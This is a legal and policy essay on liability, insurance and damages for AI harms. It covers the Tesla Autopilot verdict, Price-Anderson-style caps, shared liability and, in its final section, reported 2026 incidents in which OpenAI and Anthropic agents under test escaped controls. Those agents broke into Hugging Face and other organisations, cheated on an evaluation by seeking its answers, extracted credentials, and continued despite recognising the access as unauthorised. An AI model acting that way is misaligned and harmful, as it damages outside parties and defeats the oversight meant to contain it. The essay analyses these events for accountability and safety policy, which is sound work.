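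### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest recent test of punitive damages for an automated system arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

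In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the claimants' offer to settle for $60 million.

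The claimants argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead drivers. Tesla's supporters reply that the system met industry standards, that Tesla warned drivers to stay alert, and that the driver was mostly to blame. They also cite *Tesla v. Banner*, a similar Autopilot case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that the claimants tried the case only on strict liability, so the jury made no specific findings about how culpable Tesla was.

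Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

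Much of the $200 million punitive award depends on which compensatory figure the judges use as the base, because Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The trial court used the full $129 million, which makes the award about one and a half times the base. Tesla's supporters use only the company's share of that sum, which makes the award almost five times the base.

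| Possible result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues for basing the limit on punitive damages on the defendant's share of the loss, using the example of a company that is 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss. If the limit were based on the whole loss, the company could owe $3 million in punitive damages on a $10,000 share. The Florida Supreme Court used the defendant's share in a 2023 tobacco case, so Tesla's side has the better argument on state law.

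The same rule would greatly reduce punitive damages against AI developers whenever a criminal misused a model. In the hospital case, the jury assigned 80 per cent of the blame for a $100 million loss to the attacker and only 12 per cent to the developer. Florida's cap would limit punitive damages to $36 million if it were based on the developer's share, or $300 million if it were based on the whole loss. Yet the developer would have been just as reckless in leaving out a safeguard, however much blame the attacker deserved.

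## Harm too large for the developer to pay

Damages can deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its models have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm.

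A safeguard that cost $30 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $25 million in expected damages. The developer would leave the safeguard out, and doubling the damages to $2 trillion would not change that decision.

A company that can't pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. It also has less reason to buy insurance. For example, if someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

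The problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would expect the $30 million safeguard, installing it saves the developer the whole $50 million, so it is worth the cost. This weighs against relying on strict liability alone for the largest risks. But negligence helps only if a court could identify the safeguard as part of reasonable care, and a $100 million safeguard would not be worthwhile to the developer under either rule.

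The larger the loss, the more developers are judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that any company can insure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid it, since their net assets were in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout concluded that the race for market share discourages caution more than a lack of assets does, and doubted that OpenAI's or xAI's chief executive would behave very differently if the company had to hold $20 billion in cash. That may be right for a $20 billion loss, but on the same figures a $1 trillion loss would have exceeded the net assets of each of these companies.

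### Insurance, capital and bonds

Legislatures have several ways to put more money at stake.

| Remedy | Effect on the developer's care | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Improves it if premiums depend on safety, but can weaken it if they don't | Insurers offer too little cover for the largest losses |
| Minimum capital | Little change for companies that already qualify | Shuts out smaller companies, including careful ones |
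| Bond posted in advance | Little change if the money was already the developer's | Ties up money that may never be needed |
| Industry pool | Gives competitors a reason to monitor one another | One disaster could bankrupt several companies |
| State backstop | Weakens it unless the state charges for the risk | The state has to estimate the risk |

If the law required the developer to buy $20 billion of insurance on top of its own assets, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. Halving the risk would then save the developer $35 million instead of $25 million, which is enough to pay for the $30 million safeguard. This works only if the insurer can see that the safeguard is in place and lowers the premium.

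If the insurer can't base the premium on the developer's safety record, compulsory insurance may make smaller accidents more likely. The policy would pay all the damages from a $20 billion accident, so the developer would save nothing on them by preventing it. Trout notes that Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, which keeps those assets at risk.

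Insurers may struggle to judge an AI company's safety. Trout discusses an objection from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who point out that cyber insurers have had trouble pricing each customer's risk. An insurer could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked particular safeguards, or base premiums on rough measures such as how widely a company deploys its models. Such premiums would make rapid expansion more expensive, but they would not reward better testing.

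*Minimum capital* rules avoid this difficulty because nobody has to observe the company's care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that they can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe that care. But they exclude companies whose benefits exceed their expected harm. A $100 billion minimum would close down the $50 billion developer even if it produced $3 billion of benefits a year and $1 billion of expected harm. Much of a start-up's value also lies in its code, reputation and staff, and may disappear after a disaster, so a regulator should count only assets that victims could collect.

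A *bond* is money that the developer deposits before releasing a model and gets back if no harm appears within a fixed period. US coal mining companies post similar bonds to pay for restoring the land. If the developer used its own funds, the bond would stop it from paying that money to shareholders before victims could sue, but would not increase the amount it could lose. A $10 billion bond that earned 4 per cent a year would cost the developer $600 million a year if it could have earned 10 per cent by investing the money in its business. Bonds are better suited to smaller and more predictable costs, such as securing a dangerous model if its developer goes bankrupt.

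### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, US electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance against a major accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool. It also *channels* liability to the operator, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or one of its suppliers caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences.

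The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available after an accident at one reactor.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Shared layer | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, at about $158 million each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 per cent on the shared layer | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
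| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The industry owes nothing beyond the total. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Reactor owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The site insurance is cheap, costing an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The largest claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has required money from the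 shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

#### Why operators take care

The shared layer gives an operator little reason to be careful, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. Other pressures are stronger. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the federal regulator can impose safety requirements before one happens. The only insurer of public liability, American Nuclear Insurers, has its nuclear engineers inspect plants and charges more where they find weaknesses.

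These insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

#### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that it gives victims a guaranteed source of money, possibly sooner than ordinary lawsuits would.

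The size of any subsidy depends on the chance of a disaster. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $90 billion of damage, which is $73.7 billion more than the cap. If the annual chance of such an accident is one in 100,000, the operator avoids about $740,000 of expected liability a year. If it is one in 10,000, the operator avoids about $7.4 million a year, far more than its insurance premium.

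But an operator worth $10 billion could never have paid $90 billion. Its victims would receive more under the Act than from a bankrupt company, so most of the shortfall comes from the operator's limited assets, not the cap. For example, Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but damages to the public exceeded $90 billion and the government still had to step in. The Act would limit liability for a similar accident at three US reactors to $47.8 billion. The cap therefore subsidizes operators that could pay more, but the subsidy is smaller than the whole uncovered loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that capping liability does not limit the harm.

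### A cap that careless companies lose

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the companies responsible for an offshore well strictly liable for a spill. Congress capped their liability for damages at $75 million but did not cap their liability for clean-up costs. Regulators have since raised the damages cap for inflation.

A company loses this protection if it or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up. After Deepwater Horizon, BP voluntarily gave up the cap and committed $20 billion to a fund for claims and other costs, separate from its later civil penalty.

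Price-Anderson has no such exception for reckless operators. The oil rule is the better model for AI because it makes the cap depend on compliance. Suppose the hypothetical developer that skipped its evaluation is worth $50 billion, and the law caps its damages at $5 billion. Skipping the evaluation adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the developer keeps the cap, the added risk costs it $5 million on average, much less than the $40 million it gains. If the breach removes the cap and victims can trace the catastrophe to the model, the average cost rises to $50 million, which is more than the gain.

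The threat of losing a liability cap deters only companies worth more than the cap. If the cap were above $2 billion, a start-up worth $2 billion would have nothing further to lose. Removing the cap for any breach of a developer's safety framework would also give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, so legislatures should remove it only for breaches of specific duties, such as testing and reporting.

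### Should rival developers pay the excess?

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), Friedman proposed that frontier developers cover one another's unpaid damages. Under this *shared residual liability*, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could, and its competitors would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue could estimate each company's riskiness. Friedman borrowed the idea from the US associations that make insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer.

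Suppose the $50 billion developer causes $200 billion of harm. Its four competitors would owe the remaining $150 billion. If they accounted for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of their combined riskiness, they would owe $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion.

Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety technology and perhaps forming a joint insurer, as large US law firms have done. Their incentive is financial. If this accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the largest competitor's expected loss from another company's mistakes would be $60 million a year.

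Each competitor would still prefer someone else to do the monitoring. If an inspection programme cost $40 million a year and halved the risk, it would save the four competitors a combined $75 million but the largest only $30 million, so none of them would pay for it alone. The developer causing the risk would also have no more to lose than before, so the scheme improves its behaviour only if competitors have some power over that developer.

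Nuclear operators solved this problem after Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by taking ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. But AI developers have more secrets to protect from one another than nuclear operators do, and would not willingly let a competitor's engineers inspect their unreleased models. An independent inspectorate would be more acceptable to them, but the law would probably have to guarantee it access.

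Shared liability could also encourage competitors to agree on low standards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so five companies that all neglected the same precaution might escape liability together. Trout raises the same concern about a monopoly insurer, which may avoid funding safety research because it would raise the standard for all its customers. Strict liability would remove the incentive to keep standards low. Companies could also use safety meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers, so a regulator should attend the meetings and have access to their records.

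The scheme could also be unfair. Computing power and revenue reflect a company's size more than its caution, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small, reckless one. A $60 billion bill could bankrupt the large developer. Developers in other countries might pay nothing, which would give them an advantage. A fairer version would limit each company's bill, reduce it for good results in independent audits, and let the other members expel a company that refused to correct a serious fault. These changes would leave some catastrophes unpaid for, but that is better than bankrupting the most careful developers.

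### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Trout's 2024 proposal follows Price-Anderson closely. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable to the victims, the law would cap the damages, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful.

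Insurance would also help with overconfidence. The developers that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay now for a risk they could otherwise dismiss as distant. Kierans and colleagues also point out that nuclear law holds an operator liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operator's security was inadequate. The same rule could apply to a developer whose poor security let criminals steal a dangerous model.

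The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A radiation leak comes from a known site and instruments can measure it, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which AI incidents an insurer should cover. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to match the $15 billion shared layer, each would contribute $3 billion.

In the 2025 article, Trout recommends a narrower requirement. Only the few leading developers would have to carry insurance, for at least $2 billion, and only against specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers also could not use an insurance company they owned, since then nobody outside the developer would be checking its safety.

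Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they wouldn't sell this cover voluntarily. A few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 per cent of that amount each year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A nuclear site pays about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover. Trout expects no offers much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

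Insurance of $2 billion would pay for only 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, so it would do little for the victims of the worst disasters. It would be useful mainly because the insurer could inspect developers and refuse to cover them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from an insurance requirement, although it did not fund the research.

### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

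When Trout wrote in 2025, few business insurance policies mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover familiar problems, such as a chatbot giving false information, and courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour. Catastrophes were less likely to be covered, because most policies already excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

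Insurers were also beginning to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, announced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Interest in such exclusions was still growing in July 2026 (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that insurers were divided over AI and that most had still not addressed it in their policies, which could lead to disputed claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked whether they were covered (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

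These exclusions matter most to businesses that use AI. If the clinics whose AI model recommended the wrong drug doses had no insurance for the harm, injured patients would depend on the clinics' savings or on a claim against the developer. Businesses might become more careful, but they might also avoid useful AI or demand that developers pay for their losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) recommends for this reason that the government help build an AI insurance market.

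Developers also have difficulty buying enough insurance. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that the company had also agreed to unlimited indemnities, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Unlimited indemnities reassure customers, but after a catastrophe they would add to the claims on the developer's limited assets.

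In a February 2026 talk, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil proposed insurance requirements that grow with a model's abilities. The developer of an ordinary chatbot would need much less cover than the developer of a model that could help design a pathogen. Weil would use punitive damages for the risk that nobody can insure.

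### The state as last insurer

Only a government could pay anything close to $1 trillion, and governments have had to step in after smaller shocks. US insurers used to cover terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance the following year.

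A free backstop makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because customers and investors will worry less about a developer's risks if they expect taxpayers to pay. Trout suggests charging developers a premium for the backstop. In the opening example, the developer's assets and insurance cover the first $70 billion of a $1 trillion loss. The fair premium for the other $930 billion would be $930 million a year. The developer would then bear the full $1 billion of expected harm, and the safeguard that halves the risk would save it $500 million.

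In theory this corrects the incentive completely, which no other remedy here can do for a loss of that size. But the government would have to estimate the risk and notice when a developer reduced it. If it estimated the risk at one in 1,000 and the true risk were one in 100,000, the premium would be a hundred times too high. A premium based on audited safeguards would still be better than a flat tax, such as the per-barrel tax that finances the US oil spill fund, because a flat tax charges careful and careless companies the same rate.

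### What money cannot repair

Compensation for a death supports the family but doesn't help the person who died. A payment also can't recall a pathogen or delete every copy of a stolen model.

A large enough disaster may make it impossible to compensate victims with money. Insurers keep much of their wealth in shares and bonds, which could collapse in the same disaster that caused the claims. A government could print money to pay victims, but this would not replace the doctors, power stations or food they needed, and there would be nobody to pay if humanity went extinct.

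The law has to prevent such harms because it can't make up for them afterwards, so safety regulation matters more than damages. Shavell adds that the threat of prison can influence managers who have little money to lose. A premium or tax could charge developers for the risk that remains when they obey every rule. But if a model could cause irreparable harm, the government also needs the power to stop its release, which the European Commission has and the three states' officials lack.

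## The 2026 agent escapes as a test of the rules

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents' hacking ability. No employee told them to attack anyone outside the tests. There are no reports of injuries, and the known damage is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. But the incidents have already led to a public demand for repair, two lawsuits and an EU inquiry.

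### What the companies disclosed

The largest known incident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

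Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before it knew whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with the public models its users download. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

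OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company.

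| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside parties affected | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Three organisations |
| When | July | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic; the two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing |
| Company's public disclosure | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's | 30 July, three days after it sent notices to those affected |

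In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) revealed the use of the four accounts. More cases have emerged since. In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state's list includes the Wikimedia Foundation, a German wiki and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

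Two accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face differ, but in both, Hugging Face discovered it first. OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it connected them to the attack the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it.

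### Hugging Face asks for repair

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that in late July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' complete records for researchers to study and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to building cyber defences. TechSpot also describes these as requests that went beyond legal action or internal fixes. Hugging Face has not joined either lawsuit over the attack.

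This is close to a restorative remedy, since it combines an explanation of the failure with help to prevent the next one. When The Next Web published its article, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. It has since partly met the first. Its August account quotes the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. But OpenAI selected the quotations, and they fall well short of complete records.

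OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that helps defenders use its models, but its August account doesn't mention the $100 million. Providing that much computing power could cost OpenAI far less. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites an earlier report that OpenAI earns a 70 per cent margin on the computing it sells. If Delangue's figure is at retail prices, the cost to OpenAI would be about $30 million.

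The Next Web argues that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause. If the agents escaped by themselves, the whole field has a new problem and needs new defences, but if an engineer misconfigured the test, OpenAI owes an apology, not a fund. That may be a fair way to think about a voluntary contribution, but a victim's legal claim for damages is strongest when an engineer was careless, and there might be no claim if no reasonable precaution could have stopped the escape. The misconfiguration explanation also fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose agents exploited previously unknown software flaws.

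Delangue can't force OpenAI to do anything without suing, but he can at least attract attention, which the operators of an obscure wiki with the same complaint could not.

### The two lawsuits

The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that was not involved in the attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not seek damages. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

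California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, which would break California's unfair competition law, and that its practices are a public nuisance. It wants an injunction, the surrender of OpenAI's gains and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

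The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies, which resembles an SB 53 violation. However, SB 53's framework duty covers only catastrophic risks, and the older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

The penalty depends on how a court counts violations, a problem that also affects SB 53. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single SB 53 violation. If a court instead counted one violation for each person who relied on a misleading statement, a million such people would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. The state could therefore recover far more for the deception than for the hacking.

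### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escape?

The EU inquiry began with documents that both companies provided voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

The dates 9 and 14 October in reports on the inquiry are those of two speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. On 9 October she said the first requests had already gone to providers of the most advanced models. Bloomberg reports that requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. If these were the same requests, the AI Office sent them between 1 and 9 October. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't escape), external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

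On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers argue that both companies' incidents happened during testing and so fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

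The wording of the Act gives each side something to use:

- Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That would mean little if everything before release were exempt.
- A company could reply that this duty concerns the development of a model it sells. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
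- The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". But the Act defines this as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory in order to collect data, and neither company planned one.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the July model as one that OpenAI had "released". This contradicts OpenAI's account, but if it were true of the prototype, the exemption would be much harder to claim. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. If that model was already on the EU market, the exercise was not pre-release testing for it.

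The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the Act better, because a model under test often runs without the safeguards that protect the public after release. But a court may hesitate to approve a large fine that depends on how it reads an unclear exemption. Timing is also a difficulty, because the duties already applied when the agents escaped but the power to fine began only on 2 August. A fine for failures that continued after that date would be safest. The legislature could settle the main question by ending the exemption whenever a test affects an outsider's systems.

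### What a damages claim would need

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI's own account would supply much of the proof. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff to misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and controls OpenAI uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Claimants rarely get such clear evidence that a precaution was available and would have worked, although OpenAI could object that the current version of the software benefited from hindsight.

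The loss is the harder element. Hugging Face had to pay for investigators, staff time and rebuilt systems, and courts often refuse to compensate such purely financial losses in negligence. OpenAI could also argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's security contributed to the damage and should reduce any award.

The rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape, fits these events better than it fits most uses of AI. Testing hacking agents without their usual safeguards is also uncommon and risky, unlike running a chatbot. But a judge who thought monitoring would have prevented the escape would probably conclude that negligence law is enough. Strict liability also would not solve the problem of financial loss. Product liability fits worst, because OpenAI supplied no product to Hugging Face.

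OpenAI can't defend itself in California by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because a state law known as AB 316 bars that defense. The claimant must still prove every other part of the claim.

#### Why the next escape will be easier to foresee

Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have expected at the time. Before July, a developer could say that it had isolated its agents and had no reason to think they would find a way through several unknown flaws. No frontier developer can say this any longer, and OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot".

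The change can reverse the result of the Hand formula. Suppose monitoring a series of tests costs $500,000 and an escape would do $10 million of damage. If the developer puts the chance of an escape at one in 100, monitoring would prevent at most $100,000 of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably leave it off. If experience raises the estimate to one in ten, the expected harm is $1 million and leaving monitoring off is negligent. A developer that knew of the higher risk and still ran the tests unmonitored might also face punitive damages for recklessness.

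OpenAI's July escape may have been its second. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what the May incident meant. That explanation may not excuse the mistake, because courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. Anthropic's weakness is that it didn't find any of its incidents until it looked in July, though the earliest dates from April.

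### Why hacking crimes fit poorly

A person who did what these agents did would probably have committed a felony. The main US federal hacking law punishes *intentionally* entering a computer without authorisation, and California's punishes doing so *knowingly*. OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack a simulated target. They may have been careless to turn off safeguards, but that does not mean they intended to break into Hugging Face.

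The agents' own reasoning looks more like a guilty mind. In one passage OpenAI published, an agent describes its attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carries on with it. However, criminal law has no settled way to attribute a model's reasoning to the company that runs it, and Forlini notes that the legal status of such agents is unclear. AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't help a prosecutor prove intent.

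LASST is trying to get around the problem in a civil case. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", meaning that they deliberately avoided learning the truth. The missed warnings from May are some evidence for this, but a message that failed to reach the right manager suggests confusion more than deliberate ignorance. The group's separate claim that OpenAI's practices were *unfair* is more promising because it may not require proof of knowledge.

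The requirement of knowledge also affects compensation. California's hacking law lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking it for damage, a kind of loss that negligence law tends to exclude. Hugging Face could recover this cost under that law only by proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. A legislature could instead make developers pay the clean-up costs whenever their agents enter someone's system without permission, whatever the staff knew. It could reserve the criminal offence for people who intended the intrusion or knowingly ignored the danger.

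### Repair, deterrence and credit for owning up

Neither lawsuit is likely to repair much of the loss. LASST is not asking for money. Smalley reports that California wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, but restitution normally returns what the defendant took, and the agents took data. Each company could repair the loss most directly by paying the documented clean-up costs of every organisation whose systems its agents entered, and giving each organisation the records of what happened there. Delangue's $100 million would mainly help the wider community, so it would be a useful addition to these payments but a poor substitute for them. Hugging Face's disclosure does not include an estimate of its loss.

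A court order would probably deter a repeat better than the penalties available in California. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" other people's computers, but that would not clearly cover another accident. The order should instead require specific precautions, such as monitoring every test of a dangerous ability and having outsiders check the test's isolation first. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A court order, or a binding commitment to the Commission, would stop the company from dropping that rule when a deadline approaches.

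The incident has already cost OpenAI more than the smaller of the possible penalties. Forlini's experts valued the computing power for OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, and in late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. But a company bears these costs only if someone discovers the escape. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent at little risk.

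That is the best reason to reward disclosure. As with a skipped evaluation, reporting an escape has to cost the developer less, on average, than staying silent. A regulator could waive the fine for a first, inadvertent escape, as the FAA does for airlines, provided the developer told the victims promptly and fixed the cause. The waiver should not reduce what the developer owes the victims or apply to a repeat of the same failure.

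On those terms, Anthropic would earn most of the credit for its three incidents, because it stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review began, identified the incidents the next day and sent notices three days later. It would earn no credit for the months when it failed to look for them. OpenAI would get little credit for disclosing an attack that the victim had already announced, but some for explaining it in detail. OpenAI should lose that credit if California proves that it withheld information about the other incidents.

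Both lawsuits draw on what OpenAI disclosed. LASST quotes the company's description of its tests, and California relies on the figure of 80 that OpenAI gave its investigators. A rival that has found a similar problem may therefore decide to say less. Protecting honest reports from penalties, as US aviation does, would reduce the fear of disclosing. Victims should still be free to use the reports in court, since some would never learn without such a report that an agent had been in their systems.
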